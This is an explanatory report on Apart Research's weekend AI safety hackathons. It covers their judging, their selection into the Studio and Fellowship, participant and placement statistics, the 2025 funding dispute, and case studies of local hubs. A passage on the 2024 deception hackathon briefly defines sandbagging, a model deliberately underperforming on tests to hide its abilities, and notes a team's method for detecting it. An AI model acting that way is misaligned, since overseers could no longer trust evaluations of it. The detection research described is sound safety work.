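# Apart Research's hackathons as an entry point into AI safety careers

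## How the hackathons work and where they lead

Apart Research is a nonprofit in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its scientists study harmful manipulation by AI models, and its programmes help other people begin research. The broadest of these programmes is a series of weekend hackathons, open to anyone, in which small teams choose a problem, work on it from Friday to Sunday and submit a short report. According to Apart Research's *About*, the organisation had run more than 50 hackathons with more than 8,700 participants by autumn 2026.

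The series began on 30 September 2022 with a weekend of experiments on language models, in a style borrowed from cognitive psychology. It was partly a test of the format, and the organisers wrote in their announcement, *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*, that they wanted to learn whether such events could produce real research results, make participants more confident as researchers, and give many people a way into alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Fifteen people submitted seven projects after 44 hours and competed for $2,000 in prizes, according to *Results from the language model hackathon*. The researcher Neel Nanda co-hosted a second weekend in November, for which Apart Research's page, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, lists 25 entries. These early events were called Alignment Jams. Apart Research wrote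 in a funding bid that it held 17 in 2023 alone.

The founders saw a shortage of alignment researchers, but the field is hard to enter because newcomers usually learn research from experienced people, few of whom have time to teach. At SPAR, a remote mentorship programme, the most popular project of autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, while the least popular drew five. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's diary of the season, estimates that MATS, a well-known research fellowship, accepts perhaps 5 to 8 per cent of applicants. The applicant spent 22 hours on the MATS application and received no offer.

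Many fellowships also require a move. Pivotal (2026) brings about 25 fellows to London for nine weeks. MATS (2026) runs for ten weeks and pays for housing, meals and travel on top of a $5,000 monthly stipend, so time away from a job or family is a bigger barrier than money.

### From sign-up to prizes

The hackathons have no admissions stage. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) describes an event on 11 to 13 December 2026 about telling self-directed AI agents apart from agents under human control. Entry is free, and the sign-up form requires a name, an email address and a location. An optional question about experience in AI safety offers "No prior experience" as an answer. The form for Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), a month earlier, also required a LinkedIn and a Google Scholar profile, though people without one could type "N/A".

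The weekend usually opens on Friday with an introduction and a talk by a researcher. Participants then form teams of one to five, and many teammates have never met. According to Apart Research's *Apart Sprints*, Apart supplies starter code and project ideas, mentors answer questions on the chat platform Discord, and latecomers may join midway. Some people work from home and others at a hub, a local site that a student society or community group runs for the weekend.

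After about 48 hours, each team uploads a PDF report with a short abstract, plus any code or slides. At a June 2026 hackathon for the Global South, the report had to be four to eight pages long, according to the organiser's account in *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*.

Volunteers and invited experts then judge the reports. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging a September 2026 hackathon on responding to AI incidents, which drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Apart asked judges to give each project three scores from one to five, for how much it would matter if it worked, how soundly the team had carried it out, and how clearly the team had written it up. A three means solid work for a competent team in a weekend, and Apart expects no more than 5 to 10 per cent of projects to earn a five on any one score. Each judge also writes a critique, which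 Apart passes to the team without the judge's name. Apart estimated that judging would take twenty to thirty minutes per report.

These scores help determine who goes further, so their reliability matters. Schipper found that the average presentation score rose from 2.50 for the first four reports in the pile to 3.25 for the last four, and on rereading decided that two of the early reports had been judged too harshly. One judge with eight reports can't establish how noisy the judging is overall, but a team's place in the reading order evidently can affect its score. Schipper thought that two of the eight reports held up to scrutiny, and considered that normal for a weekend's work.

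Judging criteria and size vary by event. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) describes plans for an April 2026 hackathon on AI and biosecurity, with more than 40 judges scoring novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. It also reports that a January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation had more than 500 participants and 70 projects. Even with five people per team, 70 projects would account for only 350 people, so many participants probably never submitted anything.

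Prizes are modest. The biosecurity event offered $6,000 in total, and the December 2026 event offers $8,000 in cash, with a matching reward for anyone who referred a winner. For someone who wants a career in the field, the opportunities that follow matter more than the money. Apart promises the December winners a fast track into its fellowship, introductions to mentors and help towards a publishable write-up. Top teams may also discuss jobs or fellowships with Apart and its co-organiser Abarian, an AI security laboratory.

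The Defensive Acceleration Hackathon, held from 21 to 23 November 2025, gives an idea of the hackathons' current scale. Apart ran it with BlueDot Impact, best known for its AI safety courses, and asked teams to build defences against AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. In an appeal to donors that weekend, Apart called it the biggest AI safety hackathon to date, with more than 1,000 participants, 15 local groups and over $20,000 in prizes. Apart published the participant figure before the deadline, so it can only count people who had signed up or turned up, not those who finished.

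The local groups varied in size. BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025) lists 156 attendees for a one-day version in San Francisco, with MATS and SPAR among the sponsors. BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025) advertised a weekend in London with more than 70 builders. Durham AI Safety Initiative's *DAISI AI Security Hackathon* (2025) had 14 attendees and was open to students who were not computer scientists. In Toronto, 26 people attended, and the local host's page, Trajectory Labs' *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*, suggested projects such as a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens or a tool that helps programmers move old code into a language less prone to memory errors. Top teams could win a guaranteed place on a BlueDot course, and teams with the most promising projects could win a paid trip to London for a week in BlueDot's incubator.

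### The Studio and the Apart Fellowship

In 2023, promising teams went straight from the hackathon into a research fellowship, then called the Apart Lab Fellowship. In late 2024, Apart added a shorter programme, the Studio, between the hackathon and the fellowship so that it could look at more teams before committing months of support to any of them.

Apart usually invites the top 5 to 20 per cent of projects to the Studio, according to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*. Teams don't apply separately, because their hackathon report serves as the application. They then have about two weeks to turn the report into a polished blog post, which decides entry to the rest of the programme, according to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*. Over the next four or five weeks, the team writes a formal research proposal, sometimes as part of a grant application. The work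 is largely self-directed. Apart Research's *Welcome to the Apart Lab Studio!* describes the support as templates and guides, feedback sessions on request, and a short weekly progress form.

About 40 per cent of Studio participants go on to the Apart Fellowship, which is online, lasts 12 to 24 weeks and aims to produce a paper that a conference or workshop will accept. Fellows are lead authors of their own papers. A research project manager keeps each team on schedule. Apart provides computing power, help with grant applications and support for conference travel, but pays no stipend by default. The route from hackathon to finished fellowship takes four to eight months, at 10 to 30 hours a week.

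Together, the two selection rates mean that between 2% and 8% of projects reach the fellowship. For the great majority of entrants, any career benefit from the hackathon has to come from the weekend itself.

The cost per participant rises at each stage. In its November 2025 appeal, Apart Research said a new hackathon for 300 or more people would cost about $12,500, or roughly $42 each. A place in the Studio cost about $1,000 and a place in the fellowship about $5,000. Partners also donate computing power worth $400 per hackathon team and, for each Studio participant or fellow, at least as much as Apart itself spends. Apart described the Studio and fellowship figures as averages from recent cohorts and expected an additional participant to cost less, since its four or so full-time staff and its online systems were already in place. The cost of adding one AI safety researcher to the field also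 depends on how many participants would have entered it anyway.

Newer programmes have loosened the link between the hackathons and the fellowships, so an Apart fellow in 2026 may never have entered a hackathon. In a partnered fellowship, an outside organisation or mentor sets the research question and Apart handles recruitment and project management. Some partnered fellowships recruit through their own hackathon, but others take applications directly. Apart Research invited applications for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship until 31 May 2026. It asked fellows for at least eight hours a week and required no specific background, and the fellowship was unpaid by default. On its form for a fellowship with Heron AI Security, Apart Research asks applicants for a work sample, which could be a hackathon report but doesn't have to be.

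Apart has also planned an in-person fellowship. Foresight Institute's profile of Apart's chief executive, *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, describes six to eight weeks of full-time research in San Francisco and Berlin in 2026, with mentors joining remotely. Unlike the online route, this would require participants to move and take a break from work.

### A wide entry and a narrow exit

Apart sees its hackathons as a way for people to try AI safety research before committing to a career in it. An engineer or biologist can do a small research project in one weekend and see whether it suits them, without leaving a job or moving to another country. Apart sees what participants produce and can select them by their work rather than by their degrees or former employers. It then devotes its scarce staff time to the few who did best. The donor appeal calls this "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit",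 and treats it as part of the design that most participants leave along the way, since they gain some research experience and a report they can show.

The people in Apart's longer programmes do appear to fit this argument. Their median professional experience is 4.3 years, and 74 per cent are working professionals. But the claim that nobody need disrupt a career is more plausible for the weekend hackathon than for the programmes that follow. The fellowship takes between 120 and 720 unpaid hours, and few people can add the heaviest load, 30 hours a week, to a full-time job. Selecting people by a report written in 48 hours also rewards speed and a quick choice of topic, while much research requires patience with a difficult problem. The Studio partly addresses this weakness by giving Apart several more weeks of work to assess before it offers a fellowship.

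None of this shows whether the hackathons change participants' careers. That depends on their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened without the programme. Suppose an engineer enters a hackathon in March and joins a safety organisation in December. If the engineer would otherwise have stayed in ordinary software work, the hackathon added a person to the field. If they would have joined the following summer anyway, it brought them into the field some months earlier. If they were already on the way to that job, it may have made no difference to their career.

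A hackathon might make such a difference by introducing people to AI safety. This is most plausible for someone like a Durham student who attends out of curiosity, with no plans to work in the field. People who have already taken a course or read widely are the least plausible case, because they may have signed up after deciding on the career.

A hackathon might also supply a work sample. Renan Araujo, who ran a hackathon with Apart for about 30 people in April 2023, gave an example in a comment on Apart Research's funding bid that year. One participant had already been introduced to AI safety through Condor Camp, a programme for Brazilian university students, but was not working on AI governance. The participant led a team, won an honorary prize and used the project to get into a fellowship at CHERI, a Swiss initiative on existential risk. The hackathon may also have prompted the participant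 to apply.

A hackathon might also lead to further support, through the Studio, the Apart Fellowship or a prize such as BlueDot's incubator week. In that case the weekend serves mainly to select teams, and much of any later success may come from the months of help afterwards, or from the ability that got the team selected. Even a place in the fellowship is an effect of the hackathon only to the extent that the person could not have found similar support elsewhere, for instance by applying directly to one of Apart's partnered fellowships.

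## What Apart reports about participants and their careers

Apart has published running totals since 2023, mostly in funding bids and appeals to donors. Some include placements, Apart's word for participants or fellows who later took a position at an organisation. A dash in the table means Apart's summary from that date included no figure.

| Date | Hackathons | Participants | Reports | Fellows | Papers | Placements | Reach |
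|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 13 | 900+ | 168 | – | – | – | 30+ locations |
| Turn of 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 24 | 3 | – | 50+ locations |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | 485 | 105 | 22 | 26 | 50+ locations, 26+ nationalities |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 105 | 22 | 30 | – |
| Early 2026 | 55 | 6,000+ | – | – | 22 | – | 200+ locations |
| Autumn 2026 | 50+ | 8,700+ | 1,700+ | 100+ | 60+ | – | 120+ nationalities |

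The hackathons have clearly grown, but the reported totals aren't quite consistent. Apart Research reported 42 hackathons in its mid-2025 fundraising campaign and, in its November 2025 appeal, five hackathons since June. That would make 47, but the total it gave in November was 45. The number of reports stayed at 485 despite the new hackathons, and the number of papers stayed at 22, although the same appeal announced newly accepted papers. Apart had evidently updated some figures and carried others over.

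Only a couple of months later, Apart Research gave a total of 55 events on its page on Meetup, a site for organising local gatherings. It seems unlikely that Apart ran ten more worldwide hackathons in that time, so it may have included smaller meetings or counted some local events separately. In its 2023 bid, Apart had distinguished its 13 hackathons from the more than 69 local events held as part of them. A similar change in counting could explain the jump from 50 locations to 200.

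The figures for nationalities and papers are also hard to compare over time. According to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, a single hackathon in January 2026 produced projects from 26 countries, so the mid-2025 figure of 26 nationalities was probably too low or covered only some participants. The 22 papers had all passed peer review, while the total of more than 60 on Apart's website covers "publications in AI safety", a broader category.

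### Who counts as a participant

Apart doesn't say in these summaries whether a participant is someone who signed up, attended or submitted a report. Since a team has at most five members, 485 reports can have had at most 2,425 authors, fewer than half of the 5,000 participants Apart claimed in November 2025. The report count was probably out of date by then, but even among the 3,500 participants of mid-2025, at least 1,075 people, or 31 per cent, can't have submitted anything. The true share must have been higher, since not every team had five members.

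Individual events also lost many people between sign-up and submission. A 2023 hackathon on risks from interactions between AI systems drew more than 150 sign-ups and 21 reports, according to Apart Research, so at most 105 people could have been authors. The September 2026 hackathon that Schipper judged had about four sign-ups per entry. The totals for autumn 2026 imply about five participants per report. If the average team had three members, around 5,100 of the 8,700 participants would have submitted something.

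"Participant" in Apart's totals therefore seems to mean anyone who signed up or attended. The November 2025 total probably included the more than 1,000 people taking part in a hackathon that weekend, who would account for about two-thirds of the increase since mid-2025. Apart doesn't state whether someone who enters three hackathons counts once or three times, so the number of individuals may be smaller than any of these totals.

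### What counts as a placement

By November 2025, Apart had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. That is 0.6 per cent of its 5,000 participants or 29 per cent of its 105 fellows, though neither percentage is a success rate.

The denominator of the lower percentage includes many people who never finished a project, and people in the hackathon still under way, who had no chance to change jobs. Others will have entered out of curiosity, without wanting a new career. The numerator leaves out anyone who found a job without Apart hearing about it.

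The higher percentage assumes that all 30 people were fellows, but Apart counts hackathon participants too. Some fellows had also had little time to find a position. Apart wrote in a late 2024 appeal that the fellowship had grown from 17 fellows in the first quarter of that year to 35 in the third. Fellows have also passed a demanding selection, so many might have done well without the programme.

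The placements vary widely. In early 2024, Apart reported that two fellows had secured positions at Oxford and another had joined ARC Evals (now METR), which tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, as a contractor. Esben Kran, Apart's co-founder and chief executive at the time, mentioned in a comment on the 2023 bid that Apart had also hired from its own programmes.

Replying to a donor for Apart in 2025, Kran gave a longer list of placements. It included placements at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, the security companies Gray Swan AI and HiddenLayer, and a group concerned with AI and animals, as well as the co-founder of an AI safety start-up valued at $20 million. Four placements were at Martian, a company that was building a team to study the inner workings of AI models. Those four would be about 15 per cent of the 26 placements that Apart reported at the time.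 Apart appears to count contractors, founders and permanent researchers equally, so 30 placements doesn't mean 30 additional AI safety researchers.

Kran separately listed the training programmes that participants had gone on to: MATS, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, the ARENA course in technical skills for alignment research, the LASR research programme in London, AI Safety Camp, Pivotal, and the Constellation research centre in Berkeley. He didn't say how many participants had gone to each. A place at MATS may well lead to a job, but it isn't yet a career in the field. If someone enters a hackathon, takes the ARENA course, attends MATS and then joins a laboratory, each programme can count the same job among its successes.

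In its bid at the turn of 2024, Apart Research quoted praise for the interpretability hackathon from Chris Mathwin, whom it identified as a MATS scholar. Mathwin reported learning much more there than from other uses of the same time. Apart didn't say whether Mathwin had joined MATS before or after the hackathon, so the testimonial is evidence that the weekend was useful, but not that it led to MATS.

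### The careers Apart describes

Apart Research's most detailed evidence is individual stories. Apart named six people in its November 2025 appeal and linked to a longer list of what it called its best case studies.

Sami Jawhar is the clearest case of a hackathon leading to a job. Apart reported that he joined METR's technical staff largely because of a hackathon project. In its mid-2025 campaign, Apart had described what appears to be the same hire without giving a name. A serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics entered a hackathon that Apart and METR ran together in March 2024, and METR later hired him full-time. He also contributed to an Apart research project soon after the event, but Apart credits the hackathon for the job. Apart's explanation is plausible because METR was looking for new hires as well as new test tasks, and the hackathon let it see candidates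 do relevant work. With his experience, he might have found another way into METR, but the hackathon was evidently a direct route.

According to Apart, Cameron Tice also credits a hackathon, saying that his life changed the moment he applied for one. He founded Geodesic Research, which works on the safety of chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. Apart doesn't explain in its appeal what happened between the application and the founding of Geodesic, or how much its later support contributed.

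Two others owe more to the fellowship. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding Asymmetric Security, drawing on technical experience from the fellowship. She traces all her work in AI security to Apart. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the fellowship gave him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress".

Apart reports an estimate of what would have happened otherwise for only one of the six, Marks. His estimate suggests that he would have reached a similar position anyway, one and a half to two years later. Getting him there sooner would still be a good return on a fellowship place that costs Apart about $5,000, but it is a much smaller effect than bringing in someone who would never have joined the field. The estimate may also be inaccurate, since few people can judge well how their career would have gone without a particular programme.

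For the remaining two, Apart doesn't separate the hackathon from what followed. Prithvi Shahani used his portfolio to get a position at Anthropic, but the appeal doesn't specify which work was in it. Philip Quirke was an IT professional with no experience in AI, and called his time at Apart a "transformation". He became a research lead at Martian, took a role at the safety organisation FAR.AI, produced five papers and received $90,000 in grants. He is the most plausible example of someone Apart brought into the field, because he started outside it, but the support he received after a hackathon may have mattered more than the hackathon itself.

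Apart chose these stories because they had turned out well, and published no comparable account of people who left the field after a hackathon or never found a job in it. The stories are good evidence that the route can work, but not of how often it does. A hackathon in particular is credited in only the first two.

### Gaps in the records

In 2023, Yashvardhan Sharma, a funder who supported that year's hackathon bid, recommended that Apart track participants' new jobs, promotions and other progress. Kran replied for Apart that it hadn't had the capacity to track everyone's career, and that its information was "not comprehensive data at all". He could point to people who had changed their view of AI safety, started projects or used hackathon work in applications, but had no overall count.

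Apart did have surveys of participants' intentions. The 2023 bid cited a self-reported 9.15 per cent increase in the probability of a career in AI safety. Apart later described the same result as a rise of 9.15 percentage points, which is a different quantity. For someone who began with a 20 per cent chance of such a career, the first would raise it to about 22 per cent and the second to about 29 per cent.

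If the second version is right and applied to all 1,248 participants at the time, the hackathons would have produced about 114 additional AI safety careers. By mid-2025, with nearly three times as many participants, Apart had counted 26 placements. Its incomplete records and the time a career change takes may explain part of the difference. But people who have just enjoyed a weekend of research may also overestimate how far they will pursue it. The bids include neither the number of respondents nor any later check on what they did.

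In the later bid, Apart also reported that 80 per cent of participants rated the hackathon at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. This rating compares the hackathon with another way of spending a weekend. It doesn't measure the effect on careers, since someone could learn twice as much as they would have at home and still end up in the job they would have had anyway.

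Apart Research acknowledged that by November 2025 it still had limited data on people who took part at local sites. It expected that more of them had changed careers than it had recorded, and organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it of several who had. The 30 placements are therefore probably an undercount of participants who found jobs in the field, even if some of those counted would have found such jobs anyway.

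Apart has since begun collecting better information for at least some events. The sign-up form for its November 2026 hackathon required a LinkedIn profile and included an optional question about people's current work and whether they were open to new roles. With this information, Apart could look up entrants a year later, including those who never submitted a report. But it didn't require profiles for the December hackathon. None of the six headline totals now on Apart's website is for placements, so the most recent public count of placements is a year old.

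### The 2025 funding dispute

In its 2025 fundraising campaign, Apart Research asked for $954,800 to cover twelve months and eight full-time staff, and warned that its existing money would run out in June. It had raised about $680,000 the previous year. With only $120,000, it would have had to cut staff and all its programmes.

One donor, who had taken part in a hackathon and given about $300, valued the hackathons as an entry point to the field. But the donor asked publicly whether and why major funders had withdrawn, why Apart had no reserve, and whether it had hired too quickly.

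Kran answered for Apart Research that general funding for bringing people into AI safety came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund had turned Apart down because the fund was short of money, although its evaluator had rated the application second highest. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped and had engaged little with its applications. Kran conceded that Apart should have known more about its funders' finances. Apart had also expanded assuming its funding would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024.

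This is Kran's account, and the funders may have seen their decisions differently. They had not rejected the hackathons as such. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four of them. In January 2025, only months before the campaign, it recommended another $161,280 for monthly hackathons, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. Kran argued that a rejection doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of the idea. That is reasonable when a fund has run short of money, but an approval doesn't necessarily reflect quality either. A grant shows that a funder thought the hackathons worth trying, which is weaker evidence than a record of what participants did next.

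The campaign also affected the kind of evidence Apart published. Kran wrote that the team had been surprised by how much anecdotes mattered and had given them too little space in earlier applications. Apart responded by collecting personal stories, including 36 testimonials on its donation page. This made sense for a charity close to running out of money, but people who write in support of a programme under threat of closure are likely to be those who gained most from it, and they have a reason to emphasise its role.

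Kran also objected to the view that Apart mainly serves undergraduates. He wrote that most hackathon participants were graduate students or further on. He estimated that about 30 to 40 per cent were mid-career technical people, a figure he said he could double-check, and thought that most of Apart's impact came from this group. He added that Apart's staff spent most of their working hours on the longer research programmes, not on the hackathons.

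The mix of participants matters because a hackathon may help different people in different ways. A student already preparing for AI safety can choose from courses, student groups and fellowships. An engineer with ten years in another industry may have fewer obvious ways in, but can also apply for many jobs without Apart's help. Kran's estimate covers who entered the hackathons, and Apart's summaries don't break down placements by career stage, so there is no way to check whether mid-career participants were the ones who moved.

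Apart stayed open after the campaign, but by November it had about four full-time staff instead of the eight it had budgeted for. Kran became chair of the board and interim chief executive while Apart looked for a successor. In a comment to supporters, Apart promised to concentrate on mid-career talent, run hackathons more often and apply what it had learned from its impact evaluations.

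## What records and surveys of single events show

Organisers of individual hackathons have published details that Apart's totals leave out, such as how many people applied, how many came and how many finished a report. These records are good evidence of whom an event reached and what it cost. They are weaker evidence about careers, because organisers usually write them within weeks of the event, before many participants could have changed jobs. The organisers are also describing their own work, often while asking for money.

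The fullest records come from the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, which Apart ran with regional partners from 19 to 21 June 2026. It had 17 hubs across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Teams submitted 216 reports, and Apart gave awards to 13 of them, six as winners and seven as honourable mentions.

### From application to report

*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes how a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon organised a hub in six weeks. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia et al., 2026) describes a larger effort, in which the volunteer group AI Safety México spent three months preparing hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara.

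| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Attended | 33 | 65 (3 of them online) |
| Reports submitted | 11 | 19 |
| Reports in the global top 20% | 6 | 1 |
| Local cost | about $3,430 | about $2,280 |
| Local cost per attendee | $104 | $35 |

Gelves accepted about 60 people for about 40 places, expecting dropouts, and 33 came. Of those, 25 submitted a report, or three-quarters of attendees but 14 per cent of applicants. In Mexico, 61 per cent of those who registered attended. Montalvo and colleagues give no count of report authors but estimate about three people per report, so most attendees probably contributed to one.

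More people dropped out at other events. A 2024 hackathon on deception by AI models had 189 participants and 21 final entries, according to *Finding Deception in Language Models*. Teams had at most five people, so at least 84 participants can't have authored an entry. Apart Research's event page, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, lists 16 attendees at the Da Nang hub, though that figure may come from registrations instead of a headcount. Gelves's table of hubs has one report from the city. Organisers whose events went well are probably more likely to write about them, so Bogotá and Mexico may not be typical.

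Some of Bogotá's losses had ordinary causes. The last day was also a national election day, and one of the strongest accepted applicants had to serve at the polls. Gelves hadn't published a list of participants and their ideas, and one strong participant left partly because good collaborators were hard to find. The internet connection was unreliable, and participants paid for their own computing power, although Apart had told donors in 2025 that teams received some for free.

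### How new the participants were

In Bogotá, 13 attendees answered a survey before the event. Two had published work in AI safety. Nine had at most taken a course or read about the field, and two of those nine had no exposure at all. Most attendees were therefore new to AI safety research, but many already knew about the subject, partly because Gelves gave priority to applicants who had engaged with AI safety before and asked each of them what problem they would work on and how they would begin.

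The Mexican participants were newer to AI safety. None had published or done research in the field, and only a handful had any informal exposure to it. Most were students or early-career professionals from two partner universities. Many arrived expecting to build a product, so the organisers ran a three-hour rehearsal on the first day, and mentors then steered teams towards research questions.

If a hackathon brings people into the field by introducing them to it, the Mexican hubs had more room to do so, but their participants were also further from being able to do the work. One of the hubs' 19 reports ranked in the global top 20 per cent and four in the top half, whereas 19 average reports would have about four in the top 20 per cent and nine or ten in the top half. Bogotá, which selected for prior engagement, had six of its 11 reports in the top 20 per cent. Montalvo and colleagues considered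 the Mexican results notable and concluded that experience had mattered less than they expected, but these comparisons are evidence against that conclusion.

Experience may not explain the whole gap. Gelves credited the strong pool of applicants mostly to the hub's well-known speakers and judges, and Bogotá also had mentors available all weekend. The judging may have differed too. Apart Research told entrants in Bengaluru that judges from their own region would review their work, and the judges Gelves recruited were almost all Colombian or based in Colombia. Colombian teams took all three winning places reserved for Latin America. If judges were more generous in some regions than in others, a global ranking would partly reflect that.

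The Bogotá winners show what newcomers can produce in a weekend. One team compiled an open dataset of attacks in which Colombian armed groups used modified commercial drones, and analysed what it meant for governance. A solo entrant studied which steps in a model's reasoning fix a social bias in its answer. Each project won $1,000.

Attending a hub didn't clearly lead to better reports. In Gelves's table, which relies mostly on self-reported locations, hub cities accounted for 60 per cent of submissions (129 of 216), about 70 per cent of the top fifth and 54 per cent of the awards. Four of the six winners came from outside the hubs, including a Colombian team that took part remotely from Cali.

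### What a hub costs

Food was the largest expense in Bogotá, at $1,594. A rented house cost $528 for three nights and also gave participants from other cities somewhere to sleep. Apart paid about $3,030 of the total and the local group, AI Safety Colombia, paid the rest. LinkedIn advertisements cost $177 and brought in one application. Nearly all the others came from direct messages to community groups and professors. The Mexican hubs were cheaper mainly because universities and a state innovation centre provided free venues.

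These figures cover only the extra cost of adding a local site to a hackathon whose prizes, judging and online platform Apart had already paid for. They also leave out labour. Gelves did most of the work unpaid, on nights and weekends around a full-time job. The Mexican hubs relied on six organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, six mentors and six volunteers for 65 attendees. Paying one organiser for 100 hours at $20 an hour would have raised the cost in Bogotá from $104 to about $165 per attendee.

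Gelves argued that organiser time had limited the hub more than talent or money had, and was now limiting what happened after it. This is plausible, since 179 people had applied and many participants wanted to continue. But Gelves was asking funders to pay for a full-time position, and so had an interest in that conclusion.

### What participants reported afterwards

Sixteen of the 33 Bogotá attendees answered Apart's survey after the event, and nine answered a shorter survey about the hub. All 16 were satisfied, and their average likelihood of recommending the hackathon was 9.3 out of 10. Ten rated the weekend at least five times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Fifteen were significantly more interested in AI safety. Fourteen were trying to move into the field, and another already worked in it.

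Gelves advised treating the figure of 14 cautiously. People who enjoyed the weekend were probably more likely to respond, and if none of the 17 who didn't respond was trying to enter the field, the share would fall from 88 to 42 per cent, which would still be large. The harder problem is that Gelves had favoured applicants already engaged with AI safety and didn't report how many of the 14 had been trying to enter the field before the hackathon. Some may have attended because they were already trying to enter it.

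Nine of the 16 were continuing their project or starting related work, and five others planned to when they had the resources. Eight of the nine people who answered the hub survey planned to keep working with someone they had met. If these collaborations last, they could help people's careers in ways that a count of prizes would not measure.

Apart's wider surveys suggest that participants rate the hackathons highly but credit them with less influence on their careers. In a late 2024 funding application, Apart Research (2024) reported an average recommendation score of 8.9 out of 10, but only 5.7 for the hackathons' impact on participants' decisions to pursue AI safety careers, without giving the number of respondents. The application also quotes Joseph Miller, a participant who became a MATS scholar and worked full-time on the inner workings of AI models. Miller learned about that subject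 through the hackathons, found a collaborator and wrote a first research post, and said the hackathons had "substantially accelerated / partly caused" this career.

The organisers of a student hackathon in Chile, separate from Apart's series, tried to measure the change in interest more directly. According to *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective*, 40 people attended in person and 10 online, and 26 answered a survey. Of these, 76 per cent had never heard of AI safety before. Interest in working on it rose significantly, with a moderate effect size of 0.54, while interest in AI generally rose less, with an effect size of 0.32. But participants rated their earlier interest after the event, so they may have remembered it as lower than it was, and the organisers acknowledged that they could hardly correct for such effects. The survey is better evidence that the event introduced people to the subject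 than that it changed what they went on to do.

Little has been published about what followed the Global South hackathon. Apart chose one Mexican project, on regulating AI in a middle power, for the Apart Fellowship. It had not yet made its selection from Bogotá when Gelves wrote in July, a month after the event. By then, Gelves had held a reunion and individual conversations, shared entry-level opportunities and encouraged participants to take BlueDot courses. One of the hub's speakers was also discussing a new research group with AI Safety Colombia.

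### Hackathons with research partners

METR could immediately use the outcome of its March 2024 hackathon with Apart, because it needed tasks for testing AI agents, such as monitoring a seller's website and sending an alert when computer chips became available. The announcement, *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*, offered $20 for a good idea, $200 for a detailed specification and three times a professional's pay for a working task, or up to $4,500 for one that would take a software engineer ten hours. Participants could also question METR's staff during office hours.

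Apart Research reported that 168 participants in a hackathon produced 230 ideas, 108 specifications and 28 implementations. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) later credited the hackathon with creating hundreds of tasks for METR, which is true only if ideas and specifications count as tasks.

Ten participants, or 6 per cent, became Apart fellows, and all ten had helped implement tasks. Six months after the hackathon they were finishing five research projects. Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted two of them. Six of the fellows were moving from careers in technology and cybersecurity into AI safety, and the other four were still studying. This follow-up is much longer than those from Bogotá and Mexico, but it covers only people Apart had selected and then supported for months. Apart gave no comparable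 account of the other 158 participants.

Someone like Sami Jawhar, whom METR later hired, could also have attracted METR's attention through its own open bounty for tasks, which paid out more than $100,000 and accepted submissions until November 2024. The hackathon may have mattered most to people who hadn't heard of the bounty, or who needed a deadline and collaborators to attempt a task.

The 2024 deception hackathon also had unusually visible results. One of its top projects proposed a way to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities. The team of five included Cam Tice and Prithviraj Singh Shahani, apparently two of the six people whose careers Apart described in its 2025 appeal. Apart also reported that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used the team's method. The two careers are not independent examples of what hackathons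 do, because both people worked on the same successful project. They also suggest that a few exceptional teams may account for much of the series' benefit, in which case the average participant's experience is a poor guide to that benefit.

### A safety track at Georgia Tech

A hackathon devoted to AI safety mostly attracts people already interested in the subject. The AI safety student group at Georgia Tech tried to reach others by adding a safety track to the university's general AI hackathon, with a workshop from Apart and talks from METR and the Center for AI Safety. Yixiong, the group's co-director, reported that about 350 people attended and submitted 104 projects. Sixteen teams, about 50 people, entered the safety track.

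Teams could enter as many tracks as they liked, and Yixiong considered only six of the 16 projects solid and relevant. Most of those six came from people new to AI safety. One of these newcomers' projects tested whether models leaked private information, and another tried to measure how well models could spot misleading reasoning. Yixiong estimated that 100 people had engaged with the subject at a low or moderate level, by attending a workshop or reading the track's description, and 20 at a medium or high level.

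The track reached many people who might never have signed up for a safety hackathon, but only about 6 per cent of attendees engaged with it in any depth. Yixiong thought a stronger presence at the venue could have doubled the number of solid projects. The main organisers had shown little interest in the track, and many participants preferred tools they already knew. Apart later heard from Georgia Tech about career changes, but didn't specify whether they followed this track or another event.

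## How the hackathons compare with AI Safety Camp and SPAR

AI Safety Camp and SPAR also take large numbers of newcomers without asking them to move or leave a job. In AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, people join a small team and spend three months on a project proposed by the team's leader. SPAR pairs mentees, many of whom have never done research, with a professional researcher for about three months. The table also includes MATS, which usually comes later in a career.

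| | Apart hackathon | AI Safety Camp | SPAR | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One weekend | 3 months | 3 months, sometimes extended | 10–12 weeks |
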